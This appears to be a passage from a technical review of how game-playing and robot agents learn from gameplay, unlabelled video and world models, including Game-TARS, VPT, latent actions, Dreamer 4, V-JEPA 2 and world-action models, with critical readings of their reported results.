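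ByteDance's researchers started from a vision-language model and trained it on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of gameplay. About 200 billion were general material, such as image captions and questions about images. For part of the rest, people explained their thinking aloud as they played. The researchers turned this speech into text, which the agent learned to produce before important actions.

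A shared format can lead the agent to learn habits instead of skills. In most games the W key moves the player forward, so an agent that presses W all the time will often be right. To make the agent read its instructions, the researchers swapped keys at random in some recordings. For example, they might replace W with X and state in the instructions that X means forward. They also rescaled mouse movements at random, so the agent had to judge the mouse's sensitivity from the screen.

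Repeated actions caused a similar problem. In over 90% of steps, the player repeated the action from the step before. The researchers halved the weight of each successive repeat in the loss, so holding a key for five steps counted as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ¹⁄₁₆, or about 1.9 steps. This lowered the agent's overall accuracy at predicting recorded actions from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy when the action changed rose from 12% to 39%, and it won more fights.

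On a set of more than 800 Minecraft tasks, Game-TARS succeeded in 72% of those that involved moving around and handling objects, 55% of those that used menus and 66% of those that involved fighting. The best earlier agents succeeded in 42%, 37% and 32%, respectively. The training data included Minecraft, so these were new tasks in a familiar game.

The agent was competitive with first-time human players at four browser games that were entirely new to it, and beat them at a jumping game and a flying game. These were small tests. In two of the games a run lasted 20 seconds, the researchers took the agent's best score from at least five attempts, and the game paused while the agent computed its next move. Neither the browser games nor the comparison with earlier Minecraft agents included a specialist trained on equal data, so the results show how capable the agent is but not how much of that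 ability comes from transfer.

An ablation that left out parts of the training data gives more direct evidence. Without data from other games, the agent succeeded in 42% of Minecraft tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised this to 65%, and adding captions, video descriptions and recordings of software agents at work raised it to 72%. The extra tokens meant more training, which may account for some of the gain. Even so, the 23-point gain from other games is far larger than any effect in Gato's tests.

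The shared keyboard-and-mouse format helped only because it let the researchers add so much data from elsewhere. With less than 10 billion tokens of training, agents that used keyboard and mouse did no better than agents with commands designed for menus and buttons.

### Games written to order

In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, a project from Penn State and the game company Roblox, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used no human play, which is expensive to collect at the scale of twenty thousand hours. They asked a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) to create games that each exercise a chosen skill, such as dodging or aiming at a moving target.

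The coding agent also writes a scripted teacher for each game. The teacher can read positions and speeds from the game's memory, so it doesn't need to process the picture, but it has to act through an ordinary keyboard and mouse. A separate program checks whether the teacher has completed the task. The researchers keep only successful attempts, and train a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to copy the teacher's actions when given only the picture and the instruction.

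Automated checks reject games that are too easy to teach anything. In one check, a player that only holds down the forward key must nearly always fail. Many tasks come in pairs that share a scene but have different instructions. If the instruction is to shoot the red targets, a teacher that shoots the blue ones must fail, so the agent can't succeed without following the instruction.

With 150 hours of this play, 27 of them in Minecraft, the agent succeeded in 69.6% of Minecraft tasks, compared with 64.5% for Game-TARS. On five games built in an engine absent from its training, it averaged 0.640 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.361 for an agent trained on 1,600 hours of human play. These comparisons are between whole systems that start from different pretrained models, so they can't isolate the effect of transfer. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.7% on the Minecraft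 tasks, higher than any of the specially trained game agents.

The researchers then trained the same model on every combination of three skills, for 3,000 steps each time, and tested each version on three games from the unfamiliar engine. Each game mainly requires one of the skills.

| Skills in training | Monster Shoot (combat) | Obstacle Run (running and jumping) | Last Stand (dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|
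| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Combat, running and jumping | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.118 |
| Combat, dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| Running and jumping, dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| None (random moves) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

This is the most informative transfer experiment of the group. The single-skill agents had the same recordings of the relevant skill and the same number of training steps as the two-skill agents, but spent all of their practice on that skill instead of half. Even so, combat training worked better when running or dodging replaced half of it.

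The experiment also showed negative transfer. Adding running and jumping to the dodging training cut the score on Last Stand from 0.744 to 0.427, because the agent kept moving forward and fell. Adding combat instead reduced dodging practice by the same amount without a similar drop, so the cause was the habit of running, not the lost practice. With only ten attempts per game, the drop on Last Stand is larger than the margin of error, but most of the gains in the table are within it.

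### When other tasks help

The zeros in the table show most clearly how related two tasks need to be. Practice at running and dodging did not teach the agent to shoot, but after practice at shooting it could shoot in a game with different graphics, physics and enemies. RT-2 fits the same pattern because it applied familiar movements to unfamiliar objects but learned no new movements. The Google robot that picked up skills from the WidowX fits it too. In all of these cases, a new task benefited when the other training data contained the specific thing its own data lacked. That may be why pooling helped small datasets more than large ones, which lacked less.

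The evidence supports Rohin Shah's emphasis on varied training data fairly well. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model only on Minecraft. It succeeded in 46% of Minecraft tasks but scored just 0.028 on the five games from the unfamiliar engine. The main agent scored 0.640, having also learned from 41 generated games whose scenery, characters, camera angles and speeds the researchers deliberately varied. It started from a newer pretrained model too, so the difference can't be attributed to variety alone. More simulated games seem to help when they are designed to vary, though Shah may still be right about Atari.

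Larger networks generally transferred more and suffered less interference between tasks. Lee and colleagues' transformer adapted better to held-out games as they enlarged it from 10 million to 200 million parameters. On the WidowX skills, the best 5-billion-parameter model reached 49%, compared with 76% for the model with 55 billion. The smallest PaLM-E lost 87% of its language-generation performance when it learned to handle images and robots, while the largest lost 4%. But size didn't make up for unsuitable data. The 9-billion-parameter agent trained on 1,600 hours of human play did worse than an agent less than half its size trained on 150 hours of generated play.

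The second link of the proposal therefore holds, but more narrowly than its supporters hoped. An agent can perform a held-out task if its training covered the necessary skills, even if that training used another game or another robot arm. None of these experiments shows an agent acquiring a skill that was missing from all its data, so the data still has to include examples of each skill. A coding agent can supply them for shooting and jumping, where a short program can play well and check the result. Examples of folding a shirt are much harder to supply, and Brohan and colleagues suggested looking for the missing movements in videos of people.

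## How an agent learns to act from video that records no actions

Behaviour cloning needs observations paired with actions, but ordinary video supplies only the observations. A Minecraft video shows a block of wood breaking but not which button the player held down, and a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't show how hard the fingers grip. Researchers have filled in the missing actions by inferring them from their effects, reading them off the screen, learning a code to stand in for them and, for robots, tracking people's hands.

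### Inferring the button from its effect

For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action taken between two observations. They then used that model to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

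It may seem odd to train one model to label data for another when the logged play could have trained the policy directly. But the two models have different jobs. At time t in a clip of T frames, they estimate

policy: π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

inverse dynamics model: p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, …, o_T)

Suppose a player is standing in front of a tree. She might chop it, walk round it or open her inventory. The policy has to predict her action from past frames alone, so it has to learn what people tend to want. The inverse dynamics model also sees the frames that follow. If cracks appear in the trunk, she was pressing the attack button. This model only has to learn how the game responds to buttons, which is far simpler, and it needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well. It identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse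 movements. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of logged play would have been enough. The researchers estimated the cost of the necessary recordings at about $2,000, whereas logging 70,000 hours would have cost millions.

The policy had half a billion parameters and acted 20 times a second. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which an agent with even odds of attacking at each step would manage about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The cloned policy learned to collect logs and sometimes turned the wood into a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

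Baker and colleagues then used RL to train a smaller version, with 248 million parameters, to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The agent earned reward for each item along the way. Training ran for 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of play, and the result depended heavily on the model it started from.

| Starting point for RL | How far the agent got |
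|---|---|
| Random weights | A few sticks from breaking leaves, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Policy cloned from 70,000 hours of video | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same policy, fine-tuned on videos of the early game | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| As above, without the penalty for forgetting | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. People given the same goal managed 57% and 15%, but they made the diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

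The penalty in the last row grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the pretrained policy. The video showed people smelting iron, so the pretrained policy probably had some latent ability to do it, but the agent gets no reward for that ability until it has ore and a furnace. Without the penalty, training on the early steps erased the later skills before the agent could use them.

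In this case, video made it possible to learn a task that RL alone could not begin to learn. But VPT covered only one game. The same keys have different effects in another game, so someone would have to log more play to train a new inverse dynamics model.

### Reading the buttons off the screen

Some players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up as they press it. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used these displays to label 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games with the players' actions. The controller looks much the same in every game, so one system can read the button presses in all of them.

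The software first compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of controllers to find and crop out the gamepad. A network then takes pairs of consecutive frames and outputs which buttons are pressed and where each joystick sits on an 11-by-11 grid. The researchers trained this network on eight million artificial frames, made by pasting controllers in known states over game footage. In tests against logged play, the network identified buttons with 96% accuracy and joystick positions with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

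The policy was trained on videos with the on-screen controller masked, because otherwise it could have copied the player's inputs from the corner of the screen. The training data included only stretches in which the player was acting at least half the time, because a policy trained on all the footage too often did nothing. This filtering cut the data from 71,000 hours to 40,000.

In a more careful test of transfer than most, Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the network on it, and compared the result with an identical network trained from random weights on the same data with the same amount of computation. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% in a 3D role-playing game. These are relative gains, so 25% would turn a success rate of 40% into 50%. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game,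 pretraining raised the completion rate by 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation tasks and only 5% on tasks specific to that game.

Only two games were held out, but the results follow the same pattern as the generated games of Liu and colleagues. Fighting skills transfer because many other games include fighting, but rules peculiar to one game don't transfer. The data is also less varied than the number of games suggests, since 15 titles account for more than a third of the hours. Most are action games, and the policy reacts to a single frame without instructions or a plan. The method also relies on videos that display the player's controller on screen, which videos of physical tasks such as folding a shirt don't do.

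### A code in place of the button

For most video there are neither logged recordings nor a controller on screen. Latent actions are an attempt to do without both. A latent action is a code, learned without action labels, for what changed between two frames. Training uses two networks. An encoder sees the current frame o and the next frame o′ and outputs a code z. A decoder sees only o and z, and has to reconstruct the next frame:

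z = encoder(o, o′), ô′ = decoder(o, z)

Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average of ‖o′ − ô′‖². If z had room for a whole frame, the encoder could copy o′ into it and the code would be useless, so the designers make z very small. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) allows only eight codes, or three bits, for frames of 14,400 pixels. Its decoder also receives all the earlier frames, which already show the scenery, so the three bits reduce the error most when they encode what the decoder can't predict. In a platform game, that is largely whether the player ran left, ran right or jumped.

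Bruce and colleagues trained Genie on 30,000 hours of platform games, mainly to generate playable video, but they also tested its codes as action labels. They used the encoder to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly absent from its training, and trained a policy to predict the expert's code from each frame. They then used a small set of recordings with real actions to translate the codes into button presses. With as few as 200 such samples, the policy did as well as one trained to imitate the expert's real actions.

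*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robots in a system called LAPA. A vision-language model learned to predict the codes from an image and an instruction. The researchers then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it on real robot actions. One test used a simulated arm that pushes blocks, with 1,000 labelled recordings for fine-tuning. The table gives success rates on familiar objects.

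| Labels used in pretraining | Pretrained on the same simulation | Pretrained on real-world recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Inferred actions, as in VPT | 44.0% | 18.0% |
| Latent actions | 62.0% | 33.6% |
| True actions | 77.0% | 64.8% |

Latent actions did better than VPT's method in both columns, though the margins of error overlap in the second. An inverse dynamics model trained on a few simulated recordings is poor at predicting the actions in real ones. In another test with 7,000 labelled recordings, the two methods performed about equally well, so latent actions seem most useful when labels are scarce. They still did much worse than true labels when the video came from a different setting.

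### When the camera moves

The code will represent whatever best helps to redraw the next frame, because nothing in the training objective refers to the person acting. If the camera is on someone's head, a slight turn of the head shifts every pixel, while fingers closing on a cup change only a small patch of the picture.

To see what training does with this, split the change between frames into q, the part caused by the action, and ε, everything else:

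o′ = o + q + ε

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses the case in which both networks are linear and the change is uncorrelated with the current frame. Training is then equivalent to principal component analysis of q + ε, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. Suppose that the movement of a head-mounted camera contributes 90 units of variance and the movement of the hand contributes 10, and that the code can represent only one direction. Training will encode the camera movement, because that leaves an error of 10 instead of 90. A policy trained on these codes will therefore learn to predict head movements instead of hand movements.

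Real systems aren't linear, but Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, found a related fault in LAPA. They used pairs of recordings in which two different robots make the same movement. The encoder received robot A's current frame and robot B's next frame, and the decoder used the resulting code to predict what followed A's frame. The output looked like robot B. It would have looked like robot A if the code had held only the movement, so the code also carried the appearance of the next frame.

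Ye and colleagues had also noticed that LAPA's codes captured camera movement, and suggested that this might help with tasks like navigation. That's reasonable for tasks that involve moving the camera, but it doesn't help a robot pick up a cup.

Partial remedies include image encoders that respond less to the background, footage from more than one angle, and written descriptions of the task. The most direct remedy is to label some of the data with the true actions. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, using videos of simulated bodies with visual distractions. Labeling 2.5% of the data multiplied later performance by 4.2 on average. This takes little labeling, but it weakens the original promise of learning actions from raw video with no labels until the final step.

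### From hands to grippers

Software can estimate hand movements directly from video of people's hands. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the robotics company Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, treats people as one more kind of robot. The people wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and demonstrated each task repeatedly while trying to keep their hands in the head camera's view. Software reconstructed the head camera's path and tracked points on both hands, so it could separate hand movement from camera movement. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, the company's vision-language-action model, on an even mix of human video and robot recordings of similar tasks. The human video totaled 14 hours.

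Each task had an element that appeared only in the human video. In the egg task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed people sorting them into two cartons by colour. The robot sorted 57% of eggs correctly without the human video, about what random placement gives, and 78% with it. Adding the human video also raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%, and at tidying the top of a dresser from 25% to 50%. The gain in clearing new objects from a table was smaller, from 53% to 63%.

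Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with less varied robot data in pretraining. Human video didn't help when pretraining included no robot data, or only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. It helped substantially at three quarters and above, and even more when pretraining included other types of robot. With little pretraining, the network represented human and robot images separately, but the representations became more similar as the variety grew. This fits their explanation that the network learns from varied data what a task has in common across different bodies, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

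On this evidence, human video extends robot data but doesn't replace it. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, reversed the order and got a more ambitious result. They adapted a video-generating model to output actions as well, making it a world-action model. They trained one version on 5,000 hours of head-camera video, with actions estimated from the hands, and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They then fine-tuned both in the same way on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks.

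The two versions were close at predicting robot actions in those 15 tasks, with errors of 0.0067 for human video and 0.0071 for robot data. On 25 other tasks, the error after pretraining on human video fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours to 0.0204 with 5,000. With robot data it stayed near 0.025 however many hours the researchers added. They fitted the results for human video with the curve

L = a − b ln(D),

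where L is the error and D the number of hours. Each doubling of the hours therefore takes off the same amount, here about 0.0005, and every further step costs twice as much video as the one before.

On a real robot, the version pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the baseline. The baseline had no pretraining on either human or robot recordings, although the abstract reads as though it had learned from robot data. The only support for the claim that human video beats robot data is therefore prediction error. That comparison also favours human video in some respects. People work faster than teleoperated robots, so 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, while 100 hours of robot data contained only 8,000. The researchers kept the test tasks out of the robot data but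 don't mention doing the same for the human video, which may well show people performing those tasks. They call their results preliminary.

*EgoScale* (2026) reports that a curve of the same form fits almost perfectly for over 20,000 hours of human video, and that the error predicts how well a real robot performs. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), Dyna-2 has reached a million hours. *Open-HumanWAM* measures whether the robot completes its task, and finds that the variety of the video matters as well as the number of hours. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) labels human video with latent actions instead of estimated hand movements. All of these projects still use robot data to connect what the network has learned to a particular machine.

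### What video leaves out

Kareer and colleagues couldn't reliably tell from video how far a hand was open while it held something, so their robot learned to work its gripper from robot data alone. Ma and colleagues estimated the grip from the pose of the hand, but pose doesn't show how hard the hand is squeezing. Fingers around an egg look much the same whether they are holding it safely or about to break it. Wrist cameras give a closer view of the contact, and they improved performance on two of Kareer and colleagues' four tasks, but they can't measure pressure or weight.

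Video also doesn't record the player's intentions. A player who walks past a tree may already have enough wood, or may be heading to a village she saw a minute ago. VPT's policy can't use what happened a minute ago because it takes in only 128 frames, which *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) calculates as 6.4 seconds. The policy also couldn't be told what to do, and early trials with the videos' captions made it only weakly steerable. Kareer and colleagues addressed this by having each step of the human video described in words, which is practical for 14 hours of video but much less so for a million.

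Video also leaves out failures that nobody filmed or that an editor cut. Even an unedited recording doesn't show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. An agent that copies skilled people can make a small mistake, end up in a situation they never faced, and have no example to copy. Baker and colleagues' best Minecraft agent got its diamonds only after 1.3 million episodes of its own play, most of which ended without a diamond.

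## How predicting video gives an agent a model of the world

OpenAI's Minecraft agent could practice for more than a million episodes because failing in a game does almost no harm. A robot learning to hold an egg can't fail that many times, because it would break too many eggs. One solution is to train a network to predict the results of actions, then let the agent practice on those predictions.

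Such a network is called a world model. Often it is a video model that takes actions as well as frames, and estimates

p(o_(t+1) | o_1, …, o_t, a_t),

the probability of the next frame given all the frames so far and the action just taken. For Breakout, the input would be the last few frames and "move left", and the output would be a frame with the paddle further left and the ball further along its path. The software can then feed that predicted frame back in with another action, and so on. A chain of predictions like this is called a rollout. Many models predict a compressed state, a list of numbers that stands for the frame, because it takes less computation than predicting every pixel.

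A world model doesn't choose actions, so it isn't an agent by itself. Researchers have used world models to produce actions in three ways: by training a policy inside the model, by comparing the results it predicts for different plans, and by retraining the video model to output actions directly.

### Practising in a predicted Minecraft

*Dreamer*, a series of agents from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of practice inside a world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data, though it needed the live game to learn. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap required Dreamer 4 to learn entirely from recordings, without interacting with the game until its final test. The recordings were 2,541 hours of play that paid players had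 recorded for OpenAI's VPT.

Training has three stages. In the first, one network learns to compress frames, and a second learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's keys and mouse movements. The researchers mix noise into the frames, and the second network learns to restore them. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. It can generate 21 frames a second this way on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

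In the second stage, the researchers add two small outputs to the prediction network. One is a policy, which learns by behaviour cloning what a player does next on a given task, such as mining iron. The other predicts reward, meaning whether the task has just been completed. The network also keeps learning to predict video, but only from ordinary stretches of play, because training on clips selected for success would make it predict success too often.

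The third stage is RL inside the model. Each practice run starts from a real recorded moment. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next frame, the reward output scores it, and the loop repeats. Another new output, the value v_t, estimates how much reward is still to come, so a run can end long before the task does. For each step, the software combines the predicted rewards and later values into a return R_t and calculates

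A_t = R_t − v_t.

Training makes an action more likely if A_t is zero or more, meaning the step went at least as well as expected, and less likely if A_t is negative. Reward counts for 0.3% less with each step of delay, so it loses half its weight in about 231 steps, or 11.5 seconds of play. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the cloned one. Without such a limit, RL could favour actions for which the model wrongly predicts a diamond.

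Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's policy cloned from online video, before any RL, rarely got beyond sticks. The most direct evidence that practice helps is that Dreamer 4 was faster and had higher success rates than its own policy before the third stage, with the largest gains in success on the harder items.

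Dreamer 4 found seven diamonds after learning from recordings alone, so such learning is possible, but it may not be a good substitute for playing. OpenAI's agent, which practised in the live game, found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes that lasted only ten minutes. Dreamer 4 also received its sub-tasks in a fixed order, so it didn't have to work out that it needed iron before it could mine a diamond.

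A separate experiment tested how many action labels the world model needs. The researchers trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of those hours. They scored its predictions on a scale where 0% matches a model trained with no actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, it reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%. When the labels came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model scored 76% and 80% on the same measures in the game's two other dimensions, where the scenery is very different.

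This is encouraging for learning from unlabelled video, since the model evidently needs few labelled examples to connect button presses with their effects. But the experiment measured the model's predicted images, and the agent that found diamonds learned from recordings that all had action labels. The unlabelled video came from the same game, and Hafner and colleagues leave general internet video to future work.

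A person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The person completed five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator, where structures that nobody had built kept appearing. However, Dreamer 4's model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes turn into other items.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can simulate far more varied worlds but offers less control over them. Hafner and colleagues note that it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Those controls are enough for an agent to learn to navigate, but not to learn to use a crafting table. DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 has practised in worlds that Genie 3 generated.

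### How small errors grow

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so mistakes build up. Suppose that a model of Breakout misplaces the ball by half a pixel at every step. Suppose also that existing errors grow by 10% a step, because a ball in slightly the wrong place bounces at slightly the wrong angle. After n steps the error in pixels is

0.5 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1.

| Steps | Error if mistakes only add up | Error if they also grow by 10% a step |
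|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 28.6 |
| 30 | 15 | 82.2 |

After 30 steps, the ball's predicted position is off by almost the full width of an 84-pixel frame, although the model never added more than half a pixel of new error in a single step. If the agent restarts its prediction from the real screen every five steps, the error never gets much above three pixels.

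Dreamer 4 can't check its predictions against the real screen during practice because no game is running. Two design choices are meant to make its errors smaller and less harmful. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames when generating new ones, which makes the network less sensitive to flaws in its own output. It is also trained to predict the clean frame directly, because the more usual target (the difference between the clean frame and the noise) led to fine-grained errors that built up over long videos. Using the clean frame for both the prediction and the loss cut a standard measure of the gap between generated and real video from 124 to 57.

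### Comparing plans before moving

A robot that plans with a world model can observe the actual result of each movement. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. Their co-author Yann LeCun had proposed the underlying design.

The researchers first trained an encoder, a network that turns video into a compressed representation, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the system to predict the representation of the hidden parts instead of their pixels, so it could ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how the representation changes after the arm makes a given movement.

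To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. If z is the representation of the current camera image, s the position of the arm and z_g the representation of the goal, the software looks for the movements a_1, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖,

where P is the model's prediction after T movements. It samples hundreds of random candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

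They tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data, and compared it with Octo, a policy trained by behaviour cloning on more than a million robot recordings. The table shows averages over ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
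| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but chance can have a large effect over twenty attempts. Surprisingly, the robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

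For picking and placing, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so people did the long-range planning. The pictures were needed because errors accumulate in longer rollouts and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Even with only ten choices per movement, a plan of ten movements has ten billion versions.

Predicting compressed states makes planning much faster. Assran and colleagues needed four minutes to compute each movement with an earlier version of NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos, but only 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates. For a pick-and-place task of 18 movements, that adds up to 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed the task, and even five minutes is far too slow for most work.

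### Turning the video model into a policy

A world-action model (WAM), such as the one in *HumanScale*, avoids the search because the video model itself outputs actions. NVIDIA's guide to the field, *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, traces the idea back to at least 2023 and explains why it became popular. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has to learn from robot data how to turn words and pixels into movements. In principle, a video model has less left to learn, because it has already learned in pretraining how a scene changes when someone picks up a cup.

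*GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) applied the method to computer games. One branch of its network generates future video and another generates keyboard and mouse actions. Both use the same representation of past frames, and learning to predict video improves that representation. The action branch has no access to the frames that the video branch generates, so the software can skip generating video during play.

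This makes it easy to test what video prediction contributes. When the researchers trained the network only on actions, its average success on a small set of Minecraft tasks fell from 50.7% to 35.7%. The fall was largest in combat, from 39% to 13%. Success varied widely between tasks, but this is a more direct test than comparing whole systems with different data. Predicting further ahead also helped. GameWAM predicts a long series of actions but carries out only the first few before predicting again from the new screen. When it carried out the whole series, success fell to 41.3%.

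Guo and colleagues report that their agent had the highest average success rate on the full set of more than 800 Minecraft tasks, 46.6% against 42.5% for Game-TARS. That lead is doubtful, because ByteDance reported much higher scores for Game-TARS on all three types of task in its own paper. Guo and colleagues' agent generates each series of actions from random noise. When they reused the same noise throughout a game, the agent sometimes turned in circles and completed almost nothing. Drawing new noise for each series mostly solved the problem.

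NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes one network that handles text, images, video, sound and actions. The network is the successor to the model that Assran and colleagues tried. It can generate video from actions, and it can infer actions from video, as VPT's inverse dynamics model did. It can also generate video and actions together from an instruction and a camera image. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, the training data included 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples.

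NVIDIA fine-tuned a small version of Cosmos 3 on recordings from one type of robot arm and tested it on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each. With detailed instructions, it succeeded 39.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for π0.5, a VLA fine-tuned on recordings from the same dataset. Cosmos 3's success rate was only 30.2% when NVIDIA left out an intermediate stage of training on actions from other robots, vehicles, cameras and people. That lead over π0.5 is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from the varied action data, not from starting with a video model.

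The same stage helped with a robot and environment that were new to Cosmos 3. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the version with this stage succeeded in 24.6% of attempts, while the version without it never succeeded. By 2,000 steps, their success rates were 97.4% and 95.2%, so the main benefit was faster learning.

Runway, a company known for video generation, announced a WAM on 30 September 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1* presents the model as a way to turn video pretraining into control of real robots. The company says the model learned from video how objects behave, and that this gives it a head start on new robots, which users can build on by fine-tuning the published weights. This is Runway's claim about its own product, and testing it requires a comparison with a policy that had no video pretraining.

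### Do world-action models beat vision-language-action models?

Most of the comparisons above come from the developers of the systems. *RoboArena* offers a more independent test. Evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks, run two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The software turns these preferences into a score for each policy. According to *Cosmos 3*, the leaderboard on 30 May 2026 included the following:

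| Policy | Type | Score | Standard deviation | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 | WAM | 1870 | 122.1 | 20 |
| Spirit v1.6 | VLA | 1785 | 43 | 157 |
| DreamZero | WAM | 1732 | 37.5 | 211 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 1555 | 24.3 | 799 |

NVIDIA advertised that Cosmos 3 ranked first, but the model's 85-point lead is smaller than the uncertainty in its score. DreamZero, an earlier NVIDIA model, is clearly ahead of π0.5. Spirit is slightly ahead of DreamZero, but that difference could also be due to chance. The table therefore shows that some WAMs beat some VLAs, but gives no reason to think either type is better overall.

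The tests are also narrow. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an outside commentary, points out that they use one type of arm, mostly to pick things up and put them down, and that there are few evaluators for the growing number of policies. To try to get around this shortage, Runway ran policies inside its video world model in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, starting from the same scenes as real RoboArena tests, and had people grade the results. If the model's errors affect some policies more than others, the resulting ranking could be misleading, so real tests will still be necessary.

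*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an academic comparison of both types of starting model, found that the better one depends on the budget. NVIDIA's guide predicts that a hybrid will win.

### What does predicting video teach?

Supporters of world models often claim that a network has to understand the physical world to predict video well. Embo (2026), a robotics company whose team includes developers of Dreamer, says that predicting video teaches its model about "objects, physical interactions, and how tasks unfold", but its announcement includes no test of this.

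Kang and colleagues tested a simple version of the claim in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024) by training video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws. The generators predicted well when speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos, and failed outside it. If the training videos showed only fast balls, for example, the generators tended to speed up a slow one. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a law, and similarity depended more on colour than on speed or shape. The models were small and the videos artificial, so the result doesn't settle what a much larger model can learn, but it does show that accurate-looking video is weak evidence that a model has learned physical laws.

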